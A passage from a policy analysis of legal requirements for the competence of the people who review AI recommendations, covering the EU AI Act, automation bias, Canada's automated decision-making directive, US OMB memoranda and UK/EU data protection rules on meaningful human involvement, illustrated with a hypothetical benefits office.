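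"Separately" matters because a second reviewer catches fewer errors when both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. If each misses one false match in five and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in 25. But if the second reviewer can see that the first has confirmed the match and tends to go along with it, the pair may miss almost as many as one person would alone. Two reviewers who look at the same blurred image and the same high similarity score may also make the same mistake without influencing each other. Two signatures on a form show that two people confirmed the match, but they are weak evidence that the two checked it separately.

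The rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where Union or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate.

### Evidence that deployers already have to keep

Article 26(6) of the Act also requires deployers to keep the logs that a high-risk system generates automatically, which could help to show whether their reviewers are competent. Deployers must keep any logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months.

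The benefits office's caseworkers handle about 52,000 recommendations in six months. If the logs record both the recommendation and the caseworker's decision, the office can calculate how often caseworkers depart from the system. Suppose they do so in 1% of cases, or 520 times. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, the system made about 5,200 errors, so even if every change was right, the caseworkers caught only a tenth of them. The office would need a separate estimate of the system's error rate, but with one, a very low rate of changes is strong evidence of a problem.

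A higher rate of changes is harder to interpret. If caseworkers changed 10% of recommendations, the logs alone can't show whether they corrected every error or overturned 5,200 sound recommendations.

Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor the operation of the system on the basis of the instructions for use. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must inform the provider and the authority and suspend its use. They must also report serious incidents. Because the duty is to monitor the system, the office could discover that it misjudges seasonal workers and report this without checking how many of those misjudgements its own caseworkers had accepted. Once the office has identified the wrong recommendations, though, finding out which caseworkers accepted them would take little extra work.

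Some deployers must also assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The European Commission's *Article 27* applies this rule to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. A private employer that screens job applicants would therefore not normally have to do the assessment, but the benefits office would.

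The assessment must describe how the deployer implements the oversight measures, and the deployer must notify the authority of the results. The authority therefore receives this information without having to request it, as it must for logs. However, the office writes the description before its caseworkers have handled any live recommendations, so it can state who will review the files and what training they will have, but not how well they do in live use. Article 27 requires an update if the arrangements change, but it does not require test results.

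None of these provisions requires a deployer to use its logs, monitoring or impact assessment to test its reviewers, so a deployer can comply with all three without knowing how many errors its reviewers catch. But not knowing helps it less than it would under Article 4. If the duty is to assign competent people, a deployer with incompetent reviewers is in breach whether or not it tested them, and an investigator may be able to discover the breach from logs the deployer had to keep.

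### When the duty starts and what a breach can cost

The 2026 amendment postponed Article 26(2) but did not change its wording. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amending regulation, which changes Articles 25 and 27 but not Article 26. The duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including recruitment and public benefits. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by certain EU product safety laws, such as medical devices.

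If a system is already on the market by the relevant date, the Act will apply to its providers and deployers only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If the benefits office bought its system in 2026 and the software company never changed it significantly, Article 26(2) might not bind the office until then. A private employer whose recruitment system is similarly unchanged has no final deadline, so the duty might never apply to it.

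The possible fines are much higher than many deployers would spend on training. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard gives the maximum fine for breaching the Act's transparency rules as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and Article 99(4) sets the same maximum for breaches of Article 26. The limit is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for smaller ones. The amendment extended the lower limit to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small-business category. Member States decide whether and how far public authorities can be fined, so the benefits office may face a different kind of sanction. The amended Article 99 mentions warnings and other non-monetary measures.

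### Standards and guidelines

The Commission has defended the postponement partly by saying that technical standards were not ready, William Fry reports. European bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows one can benefit from a presumption that it meets the corresponding requirements of the Act. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission has asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to cover human oversight, among other subjects.

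The oversight standard is still a draft. DIN, the German standards body, published its edition, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026 for public comment until 7 October. The table of contents has headings for awareness of automation bias, testing for automation bias, training material and the review of oversight assignments. The only heading on the competency of reviewers is in the part on remote biometric identification, which also has one on keeping reviewers independent of each other.

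"Testing for automation bias" could mean that a provider tests its interface on typical users, or that every deployer tests its own staff. The first is more likely, because BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* describes the standard as primarily intended for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A deployer could still learn from a provider's results, since an interface that misled most people in a trial will probably mislead caseworkers too. But those results would not show how prone any particular caseworker is to automation bias.

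Older guidance can send deployers to the wrong document. The December 2025 guideline on human oversight from AESIA, the Spanish supervisor, offers recommendations until harmonised standards are available. It refers to a draft "Part 1" on logging, transparency and human oversight. By May 2026, when CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) went out for comment, Part 1 covered only logging, and human oversight had its own Part 3.

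Commission guidelines could be more useful to deployers than a standard for providers. The amended Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26 but sets no deadline. The Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* sets out plans for 2026 that include guidelines on the high-risk requirements, the obligations of providers and deployers, and the fundamental rights impact assessment. It doesn't specify whether any of them will cover how to establish that a reviewer is competent.

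The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) address which systems are high-risk, a question that comes before assigning oversight. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary, involving a human does not take a system out of the high-risk category, because it doesn't change the system's purpose or the area in which people use it. The benefits office therefore can't avoid Article 26(2) by pointing out that a caseworker confirms every decision.

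Laux and Ruschemeier point to a narrower exemption in Article 6(3), which lets a provider conclude from its own assessment that a listed system poses no significant risk. One ground is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. If the provider is right, neither Article 14 nor Article 26(2) applies. Yet people can still rely too much on a system that only supports their decisions, and no authority checks the provider's conclusion before the system goes on sale.

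No harmonised standard currently sets a test of competence for reviewers, and the Commission has announced guidelines but has not promised such a test. Deployers therefore have to decide for themselves what "necessary competence" means and how to recognise it.

### Awareness of automation bias

Article 14(4)(b) of the final AI Act requires providers to enable reviewers "to remain aware" of automation bias, the only cognitive bias that the Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier rule of EU law that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. In an opinion they quote, the European Parliament had wanted more than awareness, calling for safe design and for meaningful human oversight "based on appropriate training" to overcome the bias.

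Awareness can address only some of the causes of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier list many others from the psychological literature, including tiredness, conscientiousness, accountability for the result, interface design, workload and task difficulty. A caseworker who has learned about automation bias may check carefully in the morning and accept everything by late afternoon. A smaller caseload might help, even though it wouldn't raise awareness of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore criticise the Act for unnecessarily limiting itself to measures that raise awareness.

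They also expect some providers to treat the duty as only a requirement to notify people, which a paragraph in the manual would satisfy. They reject that interpretation because Article 14 requires effective oversight, which they argue is meaningless if nobody assesses whether the measures made reviewers aware. This is their most important argument for training because, if they are right, a record that reviewers received the warning would not be enough to satisfy even the weakest-sounding part of Article 14(4).

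Repeated warnings about bad recommendations can also lead a caseworker to overturn good ones, which harms the office and claimants. The Act mentions only excessive reliance, and Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that legislators may have chosen to tolerate human mistakes as long as decisions do not shift to the machine. The term "competence" in Article 26(2) is more balanced because it covers both accepting bad recommendations and overturning good ones.

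### Who is responsible for automation bias

The Act expressly gives the awareness duty to the provider, but the bias occurs among the deployer's staff. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer decides who oversees the system, how many files each person handles, what training they get and what happens to those who disagree with the system. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that the legal division of responsibility does not match the causes of the bias.

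The two scholars solve this by reading Article 26(2) together with Article 14, which names automation bias. Because legislators thought the bias important enough to name, they argue, a deployer should consider it when deciding what competence, training and support are "necessary". Deployers would also have to enable awareness of the bias, as far as they control its causes. The scholars call this interpretation possible and plausible, and no court has applied the duty yet because it only starts in December 2027. The interpretation is still strong, because a person could hardly be competent to check recommendations without some resistance to automation bias, the best-known reason such checks fail.

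Shared responsibility can make fault hard to assign. After a run of wrong refusals, the software company can blame the caseload and the office can blame the screen design, and both may be partly right. Laux and Ruschemeier see no precise way to separate a provider's breach of Article 14(4)(b) from a deployer's breach of Article 26(2).

### How an authority could prove a breach

Even with a clear division of duties, automation bias is hard to prove after the event. A caseworker who accepted one wrong refusal may have trusted the system too much, misread the file or misunderstood the law. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that establishing a bias usually takes many decisions. An authority could recreate the working conditions in an experiment, but they consider this likely to be too slow and expensive. They leave open whether standardised tests for automation bias will ever be good enough for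 legal use. They cite the Implicit Association Test, a well-known test for unconscious bias, as a caution because psychologists still dispute how well it predicts behaviour.

They therefore regard expert testimony as the only workable method for now. A psychologist could examine what the reviewers had been told about the bias, for example, or check the timing of their decisions for signs of inattention. In the benefits office, a series of refusals confirmed eight seconds apart would be hard to reconcile with careful reading. The expert could check the timing only if the office had logged it and kept the logs.

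People may also disagree about which outputs were wrong. In a recruitment example used by Laux and Ruschemeier, a provider treats a selection as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the most successful group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the output fails the provider's test. The person overseeing the system may still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law does not depend on the provider's threshold. If this person lets the output stand, an authority must decide whether the output was wrong before it can attribute the decision to automation bias.

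*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) gives effective oversight under Article 14 as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess.

These problems are less serious for Article 26(2) than for the awareness duty. An authority could show that a reviewer lacked competence without proving that automation bias was the cause. If a caseworker missed nine out of ten clearly wrong refusals under reasonable working conditions, it matters little whether the reason was misplaced trust or ignorance of the rules. If the conditions were unreasonable, the office may instead have failed to provide the necessary support. The authority would still need a set of cases with agreed answers. Many such cases can be found in benefits law, but questions of fairness in recruitment often have no agreed answer. An office could also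 create a set by placing known errors among its caseworkers' files.

### The case for flexible wording

The Act can be defended against the complaint that it leaves competence undefined, because high-risk systems differ so much that a detailed rule for one could be useless for another. A benefits caseworker who reads 50 recommendations a week can consider each one in turn. Someone who supervises a safety system may watch it for months before it fails, and then have seconds to react. The draft standard reflects this variety, with separate headings for reviewing outputs afterwards, responding to alerts and monitoring continuously. A test that requires catching eight out of ten errors would suit the caseworker but would be a poor measure of whether someone can stop a machine in time.

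The Act is deliberately flexible, and Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Despite their criticism, Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that prescribing specific awareness measures for every AI system could miss important context. They would prefer harmonised standards to refer to the current state of research, so that the required measures could change with the evidence. A standard might include a checklist, verified by psychologists, of the causes of automation bias and its remedies. They suggest that the "gold standard" could be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but doubt that legislators or standards bodies would impose the cost of testing on every high-risk system.

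The argument from variety is convincing against a single pass mark but much weaker against a duty to check competence in some suitable way, because each deployer could choose a test that fitted its own system and explain the choice. Cost is a better objection to such a duty, particularly for a small deployer with two reviewers and few cases. For the benefits office, with 40 caseworkers and 2,000 recommendations a week, a modest test would cost little compared with the harm that undetected errors could do. Article 26(2) does not require the office to test its caseworkers, but without a test it would be assuming that they are competent.

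## Canadian and United States rules for government agencies

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019, sorts the federal government's systems into four levels of impact and sets training requirements for each. Article 26(2) of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires competent people but leaves each deployer to work out how to get them. In the 2023 version of the Canadian directive, the strictest level required recurring courses and "a means to verify that training has been completed", which could be as simple as a list of names and dates.

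The United States Office of Management and Budget calls for both training and "assessment" for people who operate high-impact AI in federal agencies. Depending on what an agency assesses, this could mean more than recording that they completed the training.

### Whom the Canadian directive binds

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is an instruction from the Treasury Board, the committee of ministers that oversees federal administration. It binds federal departments as internal policy and does not apply to provinces or private companies. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives the number of institutions covered as about 97. The Canada Revenue Agency is not covered because of its founding legislation, although it decides on taxes and benefits for much of the population. The directive also excludes the Canadian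 Armed Forces but covers the Department of National Defence.

The directive covers systems that make or support an administrative decision, meaning one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The systems need not use AI. A simple scoring rule counts if it replaces or assists an official's judgment, but software that only checks a statutory age limit does not. The guide's examples of covered systems include one that reviews benefit applications and recommends approval or denial to an officer. The benefits office with 40 caseworkers would therefore have to comply if it belonged to a federal department and bought its system after 1 April 2020.

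An assistant deputy minister, the senior official in charge of the programme, is responsible for compliance. A department that cannot meet a requirement must explain why and ask a government-wide review board for an exception. National security systems are formally exempt, though the Secretariat wants departments to meet as many requirements as they can without harming security.

### How a questionnaire decides the training

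A department completes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire, to find out which requirements apply. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (May 2026 edition) divides the points as follows.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
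| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Total risk** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **Total mitigation** | **41** | **77** |

The department adds up its risk points. If it earns at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points (62 or more), it deducts 15% from the risk score. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the level. A score of up to 25% is level I (little to no impact), 26% to 50% is level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is level III (high), and above 75% is level IV (very high).

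Suppose the benefits office's system scored 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum, which is level III. With 62 mitigation points, the score would fall to 76.5, or 45%, which is level II. Any project with a risk score between 51% and about 59% can drop from level III to level II in this way. Under the 2023 text, the office would then have had to give its caseworkers documentation instead of courses, and it could have let the system make decisions without them.

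The discount makes some sense because good audit trails and an easy route of appeal make a project less dangerous. But departments earn mitigation points for consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy, and the Secretariat does not mention staff training in its descriptions of these areas. A department could therefore reduce the training it must provide by doing good work on privacy, even though that work does not help a caseworker recognise a wrong refusal.

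The Secretariat tells departments to choose the option with the lowest score if they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets little or no credit, but not for risk questions, where a department that knows little about its supplier's algorithm can score lower than one that knows the algorithm is risky. Departments should complete the questionnaire again before launch, which gives them a chance to replace guesses with facts. They should also be ready to produce documents that support their answers.

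### The training requirements at each level

Appendix C of the directive lists the requirements for each level. The left-hand text below comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* as amended in April 2023. The right-hand text is the replacement proposed in the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation document for the directive's fourth review.

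| Level | Training in the 2023 text | Training in the November 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| I | None | Role-based training, at a high level, on using the system appropriately and explaining its functions |
| II | Documentation on the system's design and functionality | The same as level I |
| III | Documentation; staff must complete training courses | Recurring role-based training on using the system and explaining its capabilities, including technical aspects |
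| IV | Documentation; recurring courses; a means to verify completion | The same as level III |

The 2023 requirements became stricter by level, but even level IV, the strictest, required verification only that caseworkers had completed their training. An office could comply even if its caseworkers caught no more errors after the course than before. At level III, caseworkers had to complete courses, but the appendix did not require any way of verifying that they had. At level II, a manual could be enough. The European Commission, by contrast, warned that simply asking staff to read the instructions might be insufficient, even under a literacy duty that applies to every kind of AI system.

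The general training duty in the 2023 text set a higher standard than the appendix. Departments had to provide "adequate" training in the system's design, function and implementation so that employees would "be able to review, explain and oversee its operations". Under that wording alone, a course that left caseworkers unable to oversee the system could hardly be adequate. However, the duty applied "as prescribed in Appendix C", which prescribed documents and courses, so a department could reasonably have used those to judge whether its training was adequate.

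The 2024 proposal would have removed the word "adequate" and the phrase about being able to review, explain and oversee. Departments would instead have had to train everyone who builds, uses or manages such a system, and staff whose decisions relate to it, in how to "use, oversee, explain or maintain" it. This wording names more of the people who need training but no longer states the aim as something they must be able to do.

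For caseworkers, the proposed requirements are mostly an improvement. Those at level II would get training suited to their role instead of a manual, and those at level III would get it more than once. However, the proposal would provide weaker evidence about the training, because it drops the only explicit check on completion and adds no test of learning or performance. At levels III and IV, it aims for "an up-to-date understanding" of how the system works, which is the closest it comes to stating a result. Its examples of technical content are machine learning and AI governance, and a caseworker could know a good deal about both without having practised finding errors in the system they use.

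The government published the amended directive on 24 June 2025, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Progress on AI in government*. Its numbering differs from the proposal's. For example, the duty to consult legal services moved from subsection 6.3.10 to 6.3.12. The official summary of the amendments mentions transparency, senior-level accountability, and testing and monitoring, but not training. The proposal is therefore good evidence of what the Secretariat wanted to change, but for training requirements a department should rely only on the current Appendix C.

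### What the reviews considered

The published reasons for the third and fourth reviews give no sign that either review weighed evidence on whether training works. The third review came closest to addressing the problem. In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, a staff paper written for consultation, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies explained that the directive requires training to build employees' ability to review, explain and oversee systems. In the same passage, they acknowledged that automation bias may interfere when people are supposed to reduce the risks of high-impact systems.

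That would have been a natural reason to ask whether the courses helped people resist the bias, but the paper does not list training as an issue or make any recommendations about it. Its recommendations cover matters such as the directive's scope, data governance, explanations and peer review. The paper presents its list of issues as illustrative, so the omission does not prove that staff thought training was working.

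The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) lists seven groups of changes after the third review, again without mentioning training. The review probably left the wording of the training duty largely unchanged, because the staff paper describes the earlier version with the same three verbs (review, explain and oversee) as the 2023 text.

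The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat began the fourth review with literature reviews and scans of the law and of other jurisdictions, according to its consultation page, *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*. The Secretariat wrote in its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) that rewording the training duty was meant to "add precision as to the type of training required across all impact levels". It cited no test results, error rates or studies of reviewers.

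Under the 2023 text of the directive, departments could satisfy the peer review requirement by publishing a system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The Secretariat proposed removing this option because a journal was unlikely to assess the technical and ethical issues as broadly as expected under the directive. The Secretariat could have examined the training requirement in the same way, by asking whether completing a course is a good enough sign that someone can oversee the system.

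### Whether other duties could supply the evidence

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* explains that peer review applies from level II upwards. At least one outside expert, or two at level IV, must examine the system, and the department must publish the review or a summary before launch. Because the review comes before launch, the experts can't know how caseworkers will perform on live files. They could still criticise a training course that never mentions the system's known weaknesses, and look at the results of any trial the department had held.

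Monitoring is more promising because it continues after launch. The 2023 text required departments to develop processes for monitoring outcomes on a schedule. The 2024 proposal added a duty to document complaints, unexpected impacts and cases where people overrode the system, and to use the findings to correct problems. With these records, a department could see whether overrides became more or less frequent after a training course.

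The records would still omit the most important failures. A caseworker who accepts a wrong recommendation creates no override, and a claimant who wrongly receives a benefit has little reason to complain. In the benefits office, 200 of the 2,000 weekly recommendations are wrong. Suppose caseworkers override 60 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. The override log would not include the 150 errors remaining among the 1,940 accepted files. A supervisor who rechecked 200 of the accepted files at random would find about 15 of those errors. Neither the 2023 text nor the proposal specifically requires this recheck, but a department could do it as part of its monitoring.

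Departments must also publish information on how effectively and efficiently the system meets the programme's objectives. If the objective is to clear a backlog, faster decisions could count as success even if caseworkers accepted every output from the system.

At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision. The proposal added a requirement that people review the system's decisions or recommendations "for accuracy and appropriateness" and be able to override them. This describes the reviewer's task better than the 2023 text, which required only "specific human intervention points" and a human final decision. The rule still covers only who decides and what they must check, without setting a standard for how well they do it.

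Explanations to claimants could provide some evidence in individual cases. Under the proposal, a claimant refused a benefit at level II or above would learn the main factors behind the system's output and how officers used it. If caseworkers had to explain in their own words how they used the output, with reference to the file, a supervisor could see whether the reasoning made sense. A standard sentence saying that an officer considered the recommendation would be of little use to the claimant or the supervisor.

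### What published assessments let a reader check

Departments publish their completed assessments on the government's open data portal. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a project to reduce a backlog in Employment Insurance, the programme that supports people who lose their jobs, gives a risk score of 27 and places the system at level II. The results for another Employment Insurance project, on machine learning and workload, give a higher score of 30 but place the system at level I.

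The two project teams probably used different editions of the questionnaire. If the percentage bands were the same, 27 points could exceed 25% only if the maximum was below 108, while 30 points could stay within 25% only if the maximum was at least 120. Kaye (2024) reports in *AI Governance on the Ground* that the Secretariat has revised the scoring algorithm as well as the criteria and requirements. Published scores are therefore hard to compare unless the reader knows the maximum that applied at the time.

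Each document lists the requirements for its project's assigned level. The level II project's requirements include at least one peer reviewer, while the level I project's entries for peer review and public notice are both "None". Under the 2023 training requirements, the level II project would have needed only documentation, and the level I project would have needed nothing. Neither would have had to provide a course, although both concern payments that people may rely on after losing a job.

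In the level I assessment, the department says that officers recalculate a file when a client makes an inquiry, and that an integrity branch reviews certain contentious issues to ensure accuracy and fairness. Checking how well these arrangements work would require other information, such as how often the recalculation changes the result and how often the new result is right.

A printed requirement at level III or IV would be more demanding but have the same limitation. The public could learn from it what training the department had to provide to its staff, but not whether staff took the training or now catch more errors. The Secretariat's outline of the questionnaire has no section for either.

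### Who checks compliance and what happens after a failure

The Secretariat's Office of the Chief Information Officer oversees departments' compliance and helps them complete their assessments. Approval to operate depends on a system's level. Under the 2023 text, the department's most senior official had to approve a level III system, and the Treasury Board had to approve a level IV system. Either could have asked for evidence that reviewers were ready, but the directive did not require them to.

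The fourth review proposed a signed summary to "increase and verify departmental compliance". The assistant deputy minister would approve the summary and send it to the Secretariat before a system's launch. It would explain how the use of the system was fair, effective and transparent and met the directive's requirements. The Secretariat would also publish an annual overview. The proposal put the signed summary in subsection 6.5.2, and the current guidance on the questionnaire refers to a reporting duty in that subsection, so some version of the signed summary is probably in force.

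Requiring a senior official's signature gives that official a personal reason to check that the course exists. But because the official signs before launch, the summary can't show how caseworkers perform in live use. The summary would be much more informative if departments attached the results of a trial that deliberately included wrong recommendations.

Breaches of the directive can have mild or severe consequences. Bitar and colleagues describe a government framework in which the mildest are persuasion, training, education and collaboration, and these might be the first response to a department that had not trained its staff. In severe cases, individuals could face financial penalties and institutions could lose some of their authority to act. At the time of the third review, the Secretariat had taken no disciplinary action under the directive. The fourth review proposed deleting the directive's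 section on consequences because a broader policy already covers them, so the consequences would still have applied.

The absence of discipline is weak evidence of compliance, because the Secretariat had little to examine. Bitar and colleagues counted five published assessments since April 2019. They attributed the low number to the directive's limited application to newer systems, to the pandemic, and possibly to some departments not knowing the directive existed. According to Kaye, the institutions that had used the process by August 2024 included the federal police and the departments responsible for employment, transport and veterans. A compliance rate can't be calculated from the number of assessments without knowing how many systems should have had one, and that number is even weaker evidence of whether the training took place.

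### The United States memoranda

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued memorandum M-24-10 in March 2024. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, says the memorandum made AI risk management mandatory for federal agencies. The memorandum required agencies to train and assess operators, the people who use an AI system's output in their work, and mentioned automation bias as one of the problems to combat. OMB replaced it with M-25-21 in April 2025.

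M-25-21 sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, which broadly means AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on people. The benefits office's system would probably qualify if a federal agency ran it. One of the minimum practices is to ensure that operators have enough training, assessment and oversight to interpret the output, act on it and manage the risks.

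The memorandum also requires an AI impact assessment before deployment. This assessment examines the system, including its purpose, data and likely effects, while the assessment that accompanies training concerns the people who operate the system. An agency could therefore complete a thorough impact assessment without finding out whether its caseworkers can recognise a wrong refusal.

M-25-21 does not prescribe a method for assessing operators or set a pass mark. Read literally, it leaves room for an agency to reasonably argue that the benefits office's ten-question quiz is an assessment. The stated purpose supports a more demanding interpretation, because acting properly on an output sometimes means rejecting it. A test with seeded errors would check whether operators do this, unlike the quiz. The United States rule therefore goes further than Canada's 2023 text, which required only verified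 completion at its strictest level, but how much further depends on the test each agency chooses.

Agencies can also avoid the requirement through a waiver. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a minimum practice for a particular system after deciding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must track waivers and report them to OMB. In Canada, by contrast, a department has to ask a body outside its own management for an exception. Testing caseworkers would probably seldom make the public less safe, so an agency would more plausibly justify waiving operator assessment by citing disruption to operations.

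Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they had put the minimum practices in place. If an agency records only that its operators "received training and assessment", a reader learns no more about their ability than from a Canadian completion record. Detailed results from a realistic test would show how well the operators perform.

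## Where regulators and courts look past the training record

Data protection law's rules on automated decisions depend on whether a person really took part in the decision. A regulator can therefore conclude that nobody did, even if every reviewer has a training certificate. The law doesn't prescribe a course for people who check AI outputs.

### When a human review counts

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may take such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented, and it must provide safeguards. Refusing someone a benefit has a legal effect, so if a benefits office's caseworkers merely confirm what an AI system recommends, the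 office is taking automated decisions and will probably need a law that allows them. The restrictions don't apply if the caseworkers genuinely decide each application.

EU data protection authorities explained the difference in guidelines that are still the usual starting point. According to *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's local councils, the guidelines call for human intervention that is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The person must have "the authority and competence to change the decision".

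A person may have the authority and competence to review a decision but not use them. A caseworker who confirms a refusal without opening the file, for example, adds no protection for the claimant. The test therefore depends on what reviewers do and what they can change.

The EU Court of Justice also looked beyond the lender's formal decision in its 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit agency (case C-634/21). SCHUFA calculated credit scores, and lenders decided whether to grant loans. As datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* explains, producing and passing on a score can itself be an automated decision if the score determines whether the customer gets a contract, even when a lender's employee signs the rejection letter.

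The United Kingdom has kept the distinction but changed its consequences. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

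UK organisations may now take significant automated decisions more freely, provided they offer safeguards. Tighter conditions remain for special category data, such as the health information a benefits office often holds. The law firm Shoosmiths points out that the old prohibition gave organisations a reason to have a person review each decision before it was made, and that many no longer have that reason. Some may respond by employing fewer reviewers rather than training them better.

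Organisations would still need competent people to handle complaints, because anyone subject to a significant automated decision can ask for a human to review it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, says in *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) that these reviewers should be suitably trained and able to change the decision. The ICO also wants organisations to monitor the outcomes of reviews, because frequent reversals may point to a fault in the system. Very few reversals would be harder to interpret, because they could mean either that the system works well or that reviewers habitually agree with it.

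### How the ICO recognises a rubber stamp

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists training as one of several criteria for meaningful human involvement in a decision. The reviewer should be "suitably trained and qualified" to understand the particular system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. They should also take the relevant data into account, have the discretion and authority to alter the decision, and review it while the review can still affect the outcome.

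The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision about a person. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The organisation should also keep a record of how the reviewer was involved, which is a different document from the reviewer's training record.

When the ICO examined employers' use of automated recruitment tools, it found that most of the employers thought the tools only supported their decisions, according to its *Meaningful human involvement*. They usually required hiring managers to look at candidates' scores and select people by hand. But the employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications, and the ICO often saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at the low-scoring candidates.

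In one of the ICO's case studies, a manager uses a tool that marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review all of the scores, but in practice concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated despite the training.

Because the test applies to each decision, the same reviewer can pass it on some files and fail it on others. Suppose each caseworker in the benefits office reviews 50 files a week, reading the 35 recommended grants carefully but confirming the 15 recommended refusals at a glance. Across 40 caseworkers, 600 refusals a week would have no meaningful human involvement. The average review time for all 50 files might not reveal the problem at all.

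The ICO looked at one use of AI and a limited group of employers, so its recruitment findings don't show how common the problem is across the economy. They are consistent with other evidence, though. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 UK human resources and talent professionals by Zinc, a company that sells background checks, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

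The criteria may still change. The ICO published the updated text for consultation on 31 March 2026 and says in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) that it will withdraw the previous version only once the new one is final. In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expects final guidance later in 2026, followed by a statutory code of practice. The central idea of "meaningful human involvement" is unlikely to disappear, because Parliament has written it into the Act.

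### Override logs and misleading test cases

As early as 2019, the ICO took the view that if reviewers routinely agree with a system's outputs, the decisions may in effect be solely automated, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). On this account, training was "pivotal" and was meant to teach reviewers a healthy scepticism and a sense of how often the system could be wrong. They also had to feel confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding it.

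The ICO's audit toolkit turns this into things an organisation can check. ICO's *Human review* sets out the following expectations, among others:

- a log of every case in which a reviewer overrides the AI, with the reasons
- adequate training and appropriate qualifications for reviewers
- a manageable caseload, with enough time for each task
- a documented test plan that gives the sampling method, the sample size, target accuracy rates and acceptable error
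- a way to re-examine or overturn decisions, for example if one reviewer turns out to be unreliable

Only the second item would appear in a training record. The others concern the system's accuracy and the reviewers' working conditions and decisions. An organisation that kept all of this could link a reviewer's poor performance to a heavy caseload, or see that overrides stopped after a new manager arrived. The ICO also wants the test results to go to senior management, who, unlike a trainer, can reduce a caseload.

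The toolkit also includes a form of seeded error. Under "options to consider", the ICO suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, to make sure reviewers' input is meaningful. The wording is a little confusing, because it describes supplying this information "if the human disagrees with the AI". Taken literally, this would test whether a reviewer sticks to a sound judgment under pressure. The ICO more likely means that an organisation should plant information that leads the system to a wrong output and see whether the reviewer disagrees.

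Such an exercise could provide proof of performance, but organisations do not have to carry it out, and the ICO does not say how many test cases they would need. The page also needs some care as a statement of current law, because it still refers to Article 22, which the new Act replaced, despite a notice that all of the Act's data protection provisions are in force. The test methods do not depend on the article number.

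Mystery shopping is consistent with the ICO's rejection of spot checks. A spot check can't replace the review of every case, but it is a good way to find out whether reviewers who are supposed to look at every case do so.

### California's three conditions

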